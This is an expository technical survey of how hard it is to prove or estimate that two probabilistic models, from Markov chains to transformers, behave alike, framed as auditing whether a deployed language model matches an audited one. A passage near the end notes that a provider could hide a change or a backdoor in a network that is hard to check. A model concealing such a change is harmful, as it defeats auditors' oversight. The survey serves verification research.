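The set of words that one machine is more likely to output than the other can also be complicated. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example in which one machine outputs "a" with probability ½ and "b" with probability ¼ at each step, the other swaps these two probabilities, and both stop with probability ¼. Their probabilities differ most on the set of words with at least as many a's as b's. No finite automaton can recognise this set, because it would have to count without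 limit. The distance between the machines is √2/4 (about 0.354), which is irrational even though every probability in the machines is a simple fraction.

### A threshold that no algorithm can check

An auditor with a tolerance of ε wants to know whether the distance is at most ε. Kiefer proved that this is undecidable for labelled Markov chains. The proof starts from the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any word with probability above ½. No algorithm can do this for every automaton. Kiefer turns the automaton into two labelled Markov chains and shows that comparing their distance with a threshold would solve the emptiness problem.

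Both chains first output a random word w over the automaton's alphabet of k letters. At each step, they output each letter with probability 1/(2k) and end the word with probability ½. The first chain then adds one of two new symbols, b or +, with equal probability. The second chain runs the automaton on w as it outputs the word, without revealing the automaton's states. It then adds + if the automaton ends in an accepting state and − otherwise. Let p(w) be the probability that the automaton accepts w, and let c = 1/(2k)^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of w.

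| Output | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| w followed by b | c/4 | 0 |
| w followed by + | c/4 | c · p(w)/2 |
| w followed by − | 0 | c · (1 − p(w))/2 |

The second chain gives "w followed by +" more probability than the first chain does exactly when p(w) is above ½. Let L be the set of all outputs that end in b or +. The first chain's output is always in L, and the probability that the second chain's output is in L is easy to compute. Let τ be the difference between these probabilities. If p(w) never exceeds ½, the first chain gives every output in L at least as much probability as the second does, so no other set gives a larger difference and the distance is τ. If p(w) exceeds ½ for some word w, removing "w followed by +" from L increases the difference, so the distance is greater than τ. Deciding whether the distance is at most τ therefore decides the emptiness problem.

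The excess over τ can be extremely small. If the shortest suitable word has 1,000 letters from a two-letter alphabet, c is 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and there is no computable limit on the word's length. However, Chen and Kiefer had already shown how to approximate the distance to any precision, using one sequence that approaches it from below and another from above. Comparing these sequences with τ eventually determines which side of τ the distance lies on, and the computation runs forever only if the distance equals τ.

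An auditor can avoid this problem by accepting a margin. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the auditor computes the distance to within 0.001. A result of 0.009 or less proves that the models match within the tolerance. If the result is higher, the auditor withholds the certificate, sometimes from a model whose true distance is between 0.008 and 0.01 and therefore within the tolerance.

It is not known whether an algorithm could decide if the distance is *less than* ε, as opposed to at most ε. Chen and Kiefer proved that this is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, which is awkward because the two can agree to a great many digits. Kiefer left the question open in 2018, and *The Big-O Problem* (2020) still lists it as open. Fu (2026), in *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression*, cites only Kiefer's 2018 paper for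 what makes these chains hard. (Readers who look this up should go by the inequalities, because Kiefer and *The Big-O Problem* use "strict" and "non-strict" the opposite way round.)

#### The worst prompt

For automata that read a prompt and accept it with some probability, even a rough approximation of the distance can be impossible to compute. Suppose that accepting means complying with a dangerous request, and that the audited automaton never complies. The auditor wants to know the largest difference between the two automata's probabilities of complying with the same prompt. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2014), in *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata*, recall a theorem by Condon and Lipton that covers this case. No algorithm can always distinguish a deployed automaton that complies with some prompt more than 99% of the time from one that complies with every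 prompt less than 1% of the time. The same holds for any other pair of percentages of this form, however close to 100% and 0%.

Allowing a margin doesn't help, because the auditor can't even tell 99% from 1%. The problem is hard because the auditor must search infinitely many prompts for the worst one. Limiting prompt length makes the question decidable, but the number of prompts to consider may grow exponentially with the limit. An average over a fixed distribution of prompts is much easier to approximate, since very unlikely long prompts hardly affect it.

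Fijalkow and colleagues consider an engineer who knows which transitions exist but not their probabilities, as with a chip whose parts fail at unknown rates. The engineer wants to know whether inputs can bring the chip into a desired state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Fijalkow and colleagues show that no algorithm can distinguish designs for which this is possible at all failure rates from those for which it is possible at none.

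### The cost of an approximate answer

A chain is acyclic if no path through it returns to a state. Its words have a maximum length, so an algorithm can list them all and compute the distance exactly. A language model with a limit on the length of its answers is acyclic, so undecidability is not an obstacle for it. The list may be exponentially long, however, and there is probably no fast alternative, because Kiefer proved that comparing the distance with a threshold is PP-complete for acyclic chains. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of a possibly exponential number of cases pass an easy check. An efficient algorithm for any PP-complete problem would also solve every problem in NP and coNP efficiently.

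Approximation is #P-hard if the auditor may ask for any number of digits. For this proof, Kiefer takes a nondeterministic automaton with s states and counts the words of length n that it rejects, a #P-hard problem. The proof constructs two acyclic chains whose distance is

d = y + N / (kⁿ · sⁿ)

where N is the number of rejected words, k is the size of the alphabet and y is easy to compute. Anyone who knows d precisely enough can read off N. With two letters, ten states and words of length 20, N changes the distance in steps of about 10⁻²⁶.

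The theorem assumes that the permitted error is given in binary. A request for 26 decimal places then takes only about 90 binary digits to write, and an efficient algorithm would have to be fast relative to that length. Few auditors need that much precision, and for acyclic chains and a modest error such as 0.01, random sampling gives an estimate in polynomial time.

Chains with cycles can be harder to sample because their words may be enormously long. For example, a chain with 30 states can toss a fair coin at every step and stop only after 30 heads in a row. It outputs about two billion letters on average. Kiefer gives a deterministic algorithm for chains with cycles that needs only polynomial memory, though possibly exponential time:

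1. Find a length beyond which only a negligible amount of probability remains, and ignore all longer words.
2. Go through the remaining words letter by letter without storing them, and keep an approximate probability for each machine.
3. Record which machine favours each word. Rounding can cause mistakes only for words that both machines give nearly the same probability, and these hardly affect the distance.
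4. Use a general theorem on counting in polynomial space to add up the results.

This works for machines that eventually stop. For machines that run forever, Kiefer didn't know whether polynomial memory is enough.

Exact computation remains hard even when later letters get less weight. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (Banse, Abate and Jungers, 2025) studies a distance that adds up the total variation distances over the first letter, the first two letters, the first three and so on, with shrinking weights. With an alphabet of m letters, each weight is m times smaller than the one before. A small distance guarantees similar probabilities for events that concern only the first few letters. Computing this distance exactly is #P-hard, and so is the paper's approximation scheme. The distance would also suit language models badly unless the auditor made the weights shrink more slowly, because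 with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the first token would receive more than 99.999% of the weight.

### Quick checks that give part of the answer

The two extreme distances are easy to recognise. Distance 0 means that the machines are equivalent. Distance 1 means that the output identifies with certainty the machine that produced it. Machines that stop are at distance 1 when there is no word that both can produce. If the two coin-tossing machines above never stop, each can produce any sequence, but the distance is still 1 because the long-run share of a's identifies the machine. Chen and Kiefer found a polynomial-time test for distance 1. The distance is below 1 only if some shared output can bring both machines to a point from which part of their future behaviour is equivalent, and the test uses linear algebra to search for such points.

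Chen and Kiefer apply the distance to anonymity. An observer who knows how two users behave sees a trace and tries to work out which of them left it. A distance below 1 gives the users at least some deniability. The problem becomes harder when a system can choose its actions. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some strategy based only on the current state makes the distance 1.

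#### Squared differences

Squaring the differences instead of taking absolute values gives the L2 distance, √(Σ D(w)²), which an auditor can compute in polynomial time. Because D(w)² is a product of two linear expressions, a larger machine with one state for each pair of original states can give each word w the weight D(w)², and a single system of linear equations adds up all the weights. The same method works for every even power. For odd powers the absolute value remains, and Kiefer notes that even approximating the sum is NP-hard.

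A small L2 distance does not imply a small total variation distance. Suppose one machine outputs x followed by 20 random binary letters, and another outputs y followed by 20 such letters. The machines have no word in common, so their total variation distance is 1. But each word has a probability of about one in a million, and squaring makes these probabilities much smaller, so the L2 distance is only 0.0014. A and the rounded B are almost the same machine, yet their L2 distance is larger, at 0.0027. A language model spreads its probability over far more answers, so two models with no answers in common could have an L2 distance very close to 0.

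A large L2 distance, however, implies a large total variation distance, because the total variation distance is always at least the L2 distance divided by √2. For A and the rounded B, the total variation distance is therefore at least 0.0019.

#### Bisimilarity

Kiefer cites earlier work on the bisimilarity pseudometric, which is never smaller than the total variation distance and which an auditor can compute in polynomial time. Two states are bisimilar if they output each letter with the same probability and then move to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Bisimilar states are always equivalent. The pseudometric extends this idea to states that match only approximately.

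Suppose both machines run side by side and share their random draws so that they output the same letters for as long as possible. At each step, whoever arranges the sharing knows the current state of both machines. The bisimilarity distance is the smallest probability, over all such arrangements, that the two outputs ever differ. It is an upper bound because, if the outputs agree with probability 0.99, the probability of any event can differ by at most 0.01 between the two machines.

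The outputs of A and the rounded B can diverge only when B is in state t. There, B stops with probability 0.51 and A with probability 0.50, so each visit to t carries a 0.01 risk of divergence. Over a whole run, the risk is 0.0040, while the true distance is 0.0025. An auditor can therefore certify the match from the risk alone if the tolerance is 0.005, but not if it is 0.003, even though the machines match within that tolerance too.

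The overestimate can be much worse. Suppose machine C outputs "a" and then either "b" or "c" with equal probability. Machine D also outputs "a", but as it does so it moves with equal probability to a state that always outputs "b" or to one that always outputs "c". Both machines give "ab" and "ac" probability ½, so their total variation distance is 0. But after the "a", D's state fixes the next letter while C's still allows either, so the letters disagree half the time and the bisimilarity distance is ½. The bisimilarity distance can therefore certify that two machines are close, but it can't show that they aren't. The L2 distance can show that they aren't close, but it can't certify that they are. For A and the rounded B, the two checks together place the total variation distance between 0.0019 and 0.0040.

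### Visible states and hidden states

In a Markov chain with visible states, each letter reveals which state the chain is in. Feng and colleagues found a deterministic polynomial-time approximation scheme for the distance between two such chains that run for a fixed number of steps. The error is relative, so a distance of one in a billion can be estimated to within, say, 1% of its value. This suits rare harms, since a method with an absolute error of 0.001 can't distinguish one in a billion from 0. The estimate x never exceeds the true distance d, and with a relative error of 1%, d is at most x/0.99.

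The method tracks the likelihood ratio R, the probability of the output so far under the first chain divided by its probability under the second. The distance is the average of max(1 − R, 0) over outputs generated by the second chain. With visible states, each new letter multiplies R by the ratio of two transition probabilities, so the algorithm needs only a table of possible ratios and their probabilities for each current state. The tables would soon grow exponentially, so after each letter the algorithm merges nearby ratios into their average. The merging is finest near R = 1, where an output contributes least to the distance and can tolerate the least error.

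For chains with q states and n steps, and a relative error of ε, the running time grows roughly as q²n²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 500 steps and a relative error of 1%, that expression equals 2.5 · 10¹¹, while the chains have up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. Computing the distance exactly is #P-complete even when all letters are independent, as Feng and colleagues recall.

Hidden states break the method because the probability of a word becomes a sum over many paths, and the ratio of two sums is not a product of step-by-step ratios. In the simplest example, a mixture, a service sends half its requests to a machine that outputs "a" 90% of the time and half to one that outputs "a" 10% of the time, without revealing which one answered. The first letter is "a" with probability 50%. After one "a", the probability that the next letter is "a" rises to 82%, because the first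 machine is now more likely to be the source. Every letter so far is evidence about the hidden choice, so the auditor can't summarise the past by the latest letter alone.

The algorithm has to keep a vector with the probability of the output so far under each component. Fu showed in September 2026 how to do this deterministically for mixtures of Markov chains. The set of all such vectors defines a geometric shape whose extent in one direction is twice the distance. The algorithm builds this shape one letter at a time and repeatedly merges vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Its running time contains the factor (n/ε)^(2K), where n is the number of steps, ε is the error, and K is the total number of components in both mixtures. With 100 steps and an error of 10%, this factor is 10¹² if each mixture has one chain and 10³⁶ if each has three.

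*Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) removed the exponential dependence on the number of components for mixtures in which each component outputs independent letters. The algorithm extends a collection of partial words by one letter at a time and keeps a weighted random sample of them. The equivalence algorithm of the previous section also keeps a few words to represent all the others, but it only has to preserve linear relations between their vectors. Here the sample must approximately preserve a sum of absolute values for every possible continuation, since the algorithm has not yet processed the remaining letters. The algorithm has a small probability of failure, which the user can set. The researchers also checked the proof for mixtures in the proof assistant Lean.

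The result extends to automata that process a fixed tree from the leaves to the root. Hidden Markov models that output words of a fixed length are a special case, because the letters can sit on the leaves of a comb-shaped tree while the vector of state probabilities passes along its spine. So hidden states alone don't rule out a polynomial-time approximation if the length is fixed and the auditor accepts a randomised method. But the guaranteed running time can still be impractical. For two models with 50 hidden states each, 500 letters and a relative error of 10%, it is about 10³¹ operations. Without a limit on length, Kiefer's results still apply, and Fu lists general hidden Markov models as future work.

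A language model can be treated as a Markov chain with one state for every possible text. Its states are visible, but there are far too many to list. The model's weights describe this chain compactly, and compact descriptions can make even rough comparisons hard. Feng and colleagues cite Sahai and Vadhan's theorem that deciding whether two distributions generated by arbitrary Boolean circuits are close together or far apart is complete for SZK. Researchers believe this class contains problems with no efficient algorithm.

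## The same questions for neural networks and transformers

A language model reads only a limited number of tokens at a time, its context window, so its Markov chain is finite. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) define one state for each sequence of tokens the window can hold. At each step, the chain appends the token the model draws and, if the window is full, drops the oldest. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and 011 leads to 110 or 111. The researchers trained a small model with this vocabulary and window and wrote out its whole table of transition probabilities by prompting it.

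A model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens has about T^K states. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a window of only ten gives about 1.2 · 10⁵¹ states, roughly ten times the number of atoms in the Earth. The equivalence algorithm for probabilistic automata would need about 10¹⁵⁹ operations to compare two such models. Because the states are visible, an auditor could instead run both models on every window and compare their next-token probabilities. At 10¹⁸ windows per second, that would take almost three quadrillion times the age of the universe. Real windows are far longer, and Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions for GPT-3 at about 10⁹⁶³².

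So an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is useless here. The auditor needs one that is fast relative to the size of the file that holds the weights, which is 16 gigabytes for eight billion weights of 16 bits each. How hard it is to compare two such files depends on the kind of network, the precision of its arithmetic and the exact question:

| Models compared | Assumptions | Question | Complexity |
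|---|---|---|---|
| Two ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights are fractions; inputs are any real numbers | Same function? | Polynomial time |
| Two ReLU networks with two hidden layers, or any larger fixed number | As above | Same function? | coNP-complete |
| Two ReLU classifiers | Inputs from a region with flat sides | Same top answer? | coNP-complete |
| A recurrent ReLU network and a probabilistic automaton | Unlimited precision; words of any length | Same value for every word? | Undecidable |
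| Two transformers with "unique hard" attention | Fixed precision is enough; texts of any length | Accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| A softmax transformer with two attention layers | Precision not fixed; texts of any length | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |

### ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. For instance, 2 · max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 2x − 2) are both 0 up to x = 1 and then rise with slope 2.

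*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows how to recognise every such match between networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron bends the function along one flat boundary, which in the example is the point x = 1. The algorithm subtracts one network from the other, groups the neurons that share a boundary and checks whether their bends cancel. If the bends cancel in every group, the difference between the networks has no bends. The networks then match everywhere if they agree at n + 1 suitably chosen points, where n is the number of inputs.

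This method fails with a second hidden layer, because where a second-layer neuron bends the function depends on which first-layer neurons are active. The proof of hardness turns a logical formula with n yes/no variables into a network with n inputs. For each condition in the formula, a first-layer neuron computes a penalty that is 0 if the condition holds. Other first-layer neurons compute a penalty for inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A single second-layer neuron subtracts all the penalties from 1/(n + 1) and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore outputs 1/(n + 1) at every combination of zeros and ones that makes the formula true, and 0 everywhere except at or close to these points. This means the network is equivalent to one that outputs 0 for every input if and only if no combination makes the formula true.

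A single combination that works proves that the networks differ, but with 300 variables there are about 2 · 10⁹⁰ combinations to rule out before concluding that they match. Stargalla and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture about such formulas, the time needed to decide whether a two-layer network has any bends must grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Many applications use only the top-scoring answer. A language model at temperature 0, for example, always outputs its top token. Comparing only the top answers of two models is no easier in the worst case than comparing their numerical outputs. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that deciding whether two ReLU classifiers always agree on the top answer is coNP-complete. Earlier work had proved the same for deciding whether their numerical outputs always stay within a given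 tolerance.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a word letter by letter and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, after each letter. If these numbers can have unlimited digits, one of them can store a stack of symbols, and a network with a single hidden layer can then run any computer program.

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) uses this to prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent ReLU network is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton. The automaton is the one-state machine A from the earlier sections, which outputs "a" with probability ½ and otherwise stops. The network runs a program in its hidden state and matches A while the program runs. If the program halts, one neuron switches from 0 to 1, which raises the probability of another "a" to ⅔. The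 network is equivalent to A exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. The theorem covers networks whose values for all words need not add up to 1. Limiting word length makes the question decidable, but it remains hard for exponential time, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if the limit is written in binary.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also consider networks whose probabilities do add up to 1, and ask whether the network and the automaton give any word probabilities that differ by more than a threshold c. This is decidable, because if both give a word a probability below c, the two probabilities cannot differ by more than c, and only finitely many other words need checking. This argument does not work for the total variation distance, because many tiny differences can add up to a large one. With a limit on word length, the problem is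 NP-hard, even for a network that needs only two bits per number. The network in that proof has no memory, and the difficulty comes entirely from the automaton.

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the hidden state has finitely many values and the network is a finite automaton. The problem is then decidable but still very large, since a hidden state of 1,000 16-bit numbers can take about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ values.

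### Transformers that count

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer's attention layers, each position in the text collects information from other positions, giving more weight to those with higher relevance scores. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version called unique hard attention, in which each position copies from only the highest-scoring position and a fixed rule breaks ties. The transformers in the paper accept or reject a text, as a safety filter does, rather than generate one.

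Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so there is provably no polynomial-time algorithm for it. The proof rests on the fact that a small transformer can check a very long count:

1. Write the numbers from 0 to 2^N − 1 in binary, one after another, with a marker # after each. For N = 4 the text begins 0000#0001#0010#.
2. At every #, let attention find the previous #. The transformer compares the N digits before the two markers and rejects the text unless the second number is the first plus one. This takes a network whose size grows only polynomially with N, but the text it checks contains 2^N numbers.
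3. Attach a symbol to each number and start again from 0 after reaching the end. The text is now a table written out row by row, with the numbers as column labels. To find the cell directly above, attention looks for the most recent earlier position with the same label.
4. Use each row of the table to store one enormous binary number with 2^N digits, and require every row to be the previous row plus one. Checking this involves only neighbouring cells.
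5. Accept only if the rows count all the way from 0 to the largest number that fits. The table then has 2^(2^N) rows.

For N = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ rows. The shortest text that distinguishes this transformer from one that rejects every text is doubly exponentially long. By contrast, n₁ + n₂ − 1 letters are always enough to distinguish two probabilistic automata that differ, where n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of states.

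Bergsträßer and colleagues extend the counter construction to EXPSPACE by replacing "add one" with the rule for one step of an arbitrary program that has 2^N cells of memory. Each row then records the memory at one moment, and the transformer accepts only complete records of a successful run. Deciding whether it accepts any input therefore means deciding whether the program ever succeeds, which can require exponential memory.

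Step 3 needs attention to pick the most recent match. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that if every layer instead looks backwards and picks the earliest match, deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one input can be done in nondeterministic exponential time. They leave the analysis of ordinary softmax attention at fixed precision to future work, but cite an earlier result that verification is hard for nondeterministic exponential time when a fixed-precision transformer mixes soft and hard attention.

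A context window limits how much text a model can process. Even for N = 4, the table has 16 columns and 65,536 rows and takes up about six million symbols, too many for a window of a million tokens. If two deployed models with the same finite window are not equivalent, their next-token probabilities differ after some prompt that fits in the window. That prompt is evidence of the mismatch no longer than the window itself, and anyone with both sets of weights can check it by running each model on it once. Finding it may still mean searching all 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens, and then all the longer ones.

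Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that no algorithm, however much memory it uses, can always decide whether a transformer with two softmax attention layers and no fixed precision accepts at least one text. Their transformers ignore the order of the tokens. Attention that weights all positions equally computes each token's share of the text, and the network can combine these shares to test any polynomial condition on the token counts.

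Suppose a transformer accepts a text with x copies of one token and y copies of another exactly when y is at least 1 and x² = 61y² + 1. The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the shortest accepted text has about two billion tokens. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide for every transformer of this kind whether it accepts any text. A transformer that accepts no text is equivalent to one that rejects everything, so equivalence is undecidable too. These undecidability results depend on arithmetic that becomes more precise as the text gets longer, which no deployed model has.

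### Turning a transformer into an automaton

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026), Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues proposed avoiding these obstacles by converting the transformer into a weighted automaton, whose transitions can have any numbers as weights. The auditor could then use the fast algorithms for automata. The method applies to transformers with one attention layer and has two stages.

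The first stage rewrites attention as a recurrent network. Attention computes a weighted average over the text so far, where the weights depend on a "query" from the last token. For a given query, a recurrent network can update this average by storing it along with the total weight. (The published version divides by the total weight once too often in the last step, which is easy to correct.) But the construction needs the query in advance, and the network receives the last token only at the end. In a one-layer model without position information, the network could keep a separate average for every possible last token, which would mean 128,256 averages for Llama 3's vocabulary. This would not work with a second layer, because its queries depend on the whole text.

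The second stage uses a Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every possible beginning of a word and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the value of the word that joins the two. For machine A, whose word of n a's has probability ½ⁿ⁺¹, the table starts like this:

| | empty | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **empty** | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ |
| **a** | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 |
| **aa** | ⅛ | 1/16 | 1/32 |

Every row is half the row above, so the matrix has rank 1. By a classical theorem, the smallest weighted automaton has as many states as the rank of the full, infinite matrix, so one state is enough here. Machine B has two states but gives the same table, so one state is enough for it too. Agarwal and colleagues fill in the table for all beginnings and endings of up to θ tokens, keep its r most important components and use them to build an automaton with r states.

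The number of rows grows as the vocabulary size to the power θ. With 128,256 tokens, θ = 1 gives a table of about 16 billion entries, which a large computer could handle. With θ = 2, the table has 3 · 10²⁰ entries, and extracting the components takes around 4 · 10³⁰ operations. The method also puts no limit on how many components a good approximation needs. Some automaton always reproduces the transformer on short texts, because there are finitely many of them and an automaton can store them all. But an auditor needs a small automaton, and the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

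The method also converts a different function from the one that matters for an audit. Agarwal and colleagues define the transformer's output as one number computed at the last position. An audit concerns the probability of a whole answer, which is a product over all positions, and their theorem about attention doesn't cover that product.

The paper's second contribution is an identity test, which compares samples from an unknown model with a known automaton. The test picks a length θ that the automaton's outputs rarely exceed, rejects the model if too many of its samples are longer than θ, and otherwise applies an existing test for finite sets to the remaining samples. The number of samples required grows roughly as k / log k, where k is the number of strings up to length θ. The test needs on the order of 10⁹ samples when θ is two tokens and 10⁴⁹ when θ is ten.

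The guarantee is also weaker than stated. According to the theorem, the test accepts every model closer than ε and rejects every model further away, but no finite sample can separate models just below a threshold from models just above it. The underlying test distinguishes only distances below ε/3 from distances above ε. The proof assumes that if the total distance is below ε, the part due to short strings is below ε/3, but all of the distance could come from short strings. A corrected theorem would need a gap between the models the test must accept and those it must reject.

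The link between attention with a fixed query and a recurrent network is therefore the secure part of the result. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially, which kept them from trying the method on a real transformer. They suggest randomised algorithms that would avoid building the whole matrix. They expect any automaton-based approach to face the same trade-off, but have not proved this.

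### What verifiers can prove

Software can prove that two small neural networks behave alike on a limited set of inputs. A verifier starts from a region of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. Doing this separately for two networks loses too much information. If a neuron's output lies between 0 and 10 in both, subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 10, even if the two outputs are never more than 0.1 apart. Differential verification instead tracks the range of the difference. When that range is too wide to prove the claim, the verifier can split the region in half and check each half.

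Teuber and colleagues built such a verifier, VeryDiff, and tested it on networks that had been pruned, or made smaller by removing parts. In the test of whether numerical outputs stay within a tolerance, VeryDiff proved 150 cases for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, while the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 121. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 175. However, α,β-CROWN found more mismatches between the digit networks, with 110 compared with VeryDiff's 62.

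Tracking the difference did not help to prove that two networks always give the same top answer, because a large region usually contains inputs where the two best scores are almost equal and a tiny change can swap them. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. If it gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.9, that answer's score leads every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The top answer then stays the same if each score changes by less than half that amount. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 claims of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the cases both solved, VeryDiff's median speedup was more than 300-fold. The certificate does not cover borderline inputs, which may be the ones a regulator cares about most when a model decides whether to refuse a request.

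Quantization calls for a verifier that also handles rounding inside the network. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, bound the difference between a network and its quantized version, for networks of 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits. For one of the collision-avoidance networks, they chose five inputs and five error limits, which makes 25 claims. They repeated this for larger and larger regions around the inputs, measured in steps on the 8-bit input scale. The better of their two fast analyses proved this many of the 25:

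| Bits | 3 steps | 6 steps | 13 steps | 19 steps | 26 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Network size matters as much as the region does. For digit recognition, the analysis was tested on 150 claims per network, with each pixel allowed to change by up to three brightness levels. At 4 bits, it proved 88 claims for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. For the largest network, with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and about four million parameters, it proved one, taking an average of five minutes per claim. Yet quantization had lowered that network's accuracy only from 97.97% to 97.71%.

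Zhang and colleagues don't know how many of the unproved claims are false. When the fast analysis fails, their tool passes the claim to an exact solver, which can in principle prove or disprove it but is stopped after an hour. The solver settled many of the remaining claims. Language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the largest of these networks, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as still largely out of reach for verification tools.

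### Ordinary models and known changes

The hardness proofs use networks designed to encode a formula or a counter, and nobody has shown that training produces such networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact constructions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, which may be easier to verify. Two ordinary models could therefore be much easier to compare than the theorems suggest, although the verifiers' results so far show little sign of this at scale.

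An auditor who suspects deliberate deception has less reason to be reassured, because a provider who wanted to conceal a change could choose a network that is hard to check. The two-layer network in the proof by Stargalla and colleagues outputs 0 everywhere except near a few special inputs, much like a model with a hidden backdoor.

The theorems also assume that the auditor receives only the two networks, with no record of how one was changed into the other. An honest provider can supply that record. Reordering the neurons of a ReLU network doesn't change the function it computes, and neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. A list of such changes is a short proof of equivalence, which the auditor can check in about the time it takes to read both files, assuming exact arithmetic.

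For some small changes, the effect on the model's output can be bounded for all prompts. Suppose a patch alters only the last layer, which turns a list of numbers into a score for each token. In many language models, an earlier step scales this list to a roughly fixed Euclidean length, say 64. If the patch moves each token's weights by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.000001, no score can change by more than 0.000064. The total variation distance between the next-token probabilities is then at most half that, 0.000032, whatever the prompt. For an answer of 500 tokens, the total variation distance between the probabilities of whole answers is at most 0.016.

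If the weights move by 0.01 instead, as they might with coarser rounding, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.3 on the distance at every token, which is too loose to be useful for long answers. Quantization usually alters the earlier layers too, and later layers can amplify the resulting errors.

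## What samples and queries can establish

When an auditor can't get a proof from the weights, they can run both models and compare their behavior. If the auditor can see the probability each model assigns to any given response, about 18,400 responses are enough to estimate the average distance between the models to within 0.01, regardless of model size. If the deployed model returns only text, the same estimate can require more samples than anyone could collect.

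### The distance as an average

Let P(w) and Q(w) be the probabilities that the audited and deployed models give to a response w to some prompt. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the total by which P exceeds Q on some responses equals the total by which Q exceeds P on the others. Each of these totals is the total variation distance:

d = Σ max(0, P(w) − Q(w)) = Σ P(w) · max(0, 1 − Q(w)/P(w))

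The last sum is the average of a score, max(0, 1 − Q(w)/P(w)), over responses drawn from the audited model. A response scores 0 if the deployed model is at least as likely as the audited model to give it, 0.5 if the deployed model is half as likely, and 1 if the deployed model never gives it.

The auditor draws a prompt at random from a fixed distribution, has the audited model answer it, and records the probability the deployed model assigns to that answer. Repeating this with new prompts and averaging the scores estimates the average distance between the models over the prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is off by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). For t = 0.01, this bound falls to 5% at about 18,400 responses, or 9.2 million tokens at 500 tokens per response.

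Halving the error takes four times as many responses. The number of responses needed doesn't depend on the vocabulary, the length of the answers or the number of weights. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) proves that auditors like this one, who can both draw samples and look up probabilities, cannot in general avoid this quadratic growth.

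Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* that small errors in the probabilities make the estimate only slightly worse. If the deployed model's probability for each token is off by up to 0.002%, its probability for a 500-token response is off by up to about 1%, which shifts the estimate by at most about 0.01. For some distributions, such as certain models of magnetism, computing even one probability is #P-hard. Language models avoid this problem because one pass over a text gives the probability of every token in it.

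Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, where scores are spread as widely as possible. For two nearly identical models, the estimate can be much more accurate than the inequality guarantees. Machine A and the rounded machine B are 0.0025 apart, and the words "aa" and "aaa" score 0.005 and 0.0076. A thousand words from A would usually put the estimate between 0.0021 and 0.0029. An auditor who doesn't already know the two models should be careful about assuming this accuracy, because a small sample may miss a rare response that scores 1.

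#### Why this does not contradict #P-hardness

Kiefer's #P-hardness theorem concerns errors far smaller than any auditor needs. In the example with ten states and words of length 20, the error would have to be about 3 · 10⁻²⁷. Sampling to that precision would take about 2 · 10⁵³ responses, because each additional decimal digit requires 100 times as many.

The method is randomized, and its error is absolute. *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems* (2025), which applies the same average to models from statistical physics, treats absolute error as the easy case. Rare harms can require an absolute error ε of 0.0001, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 184 million responses. Feng and colleagues listed finding an efficient deterministic method for several related families of distributions as an open problem.

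### Honest probabilities and average prompts

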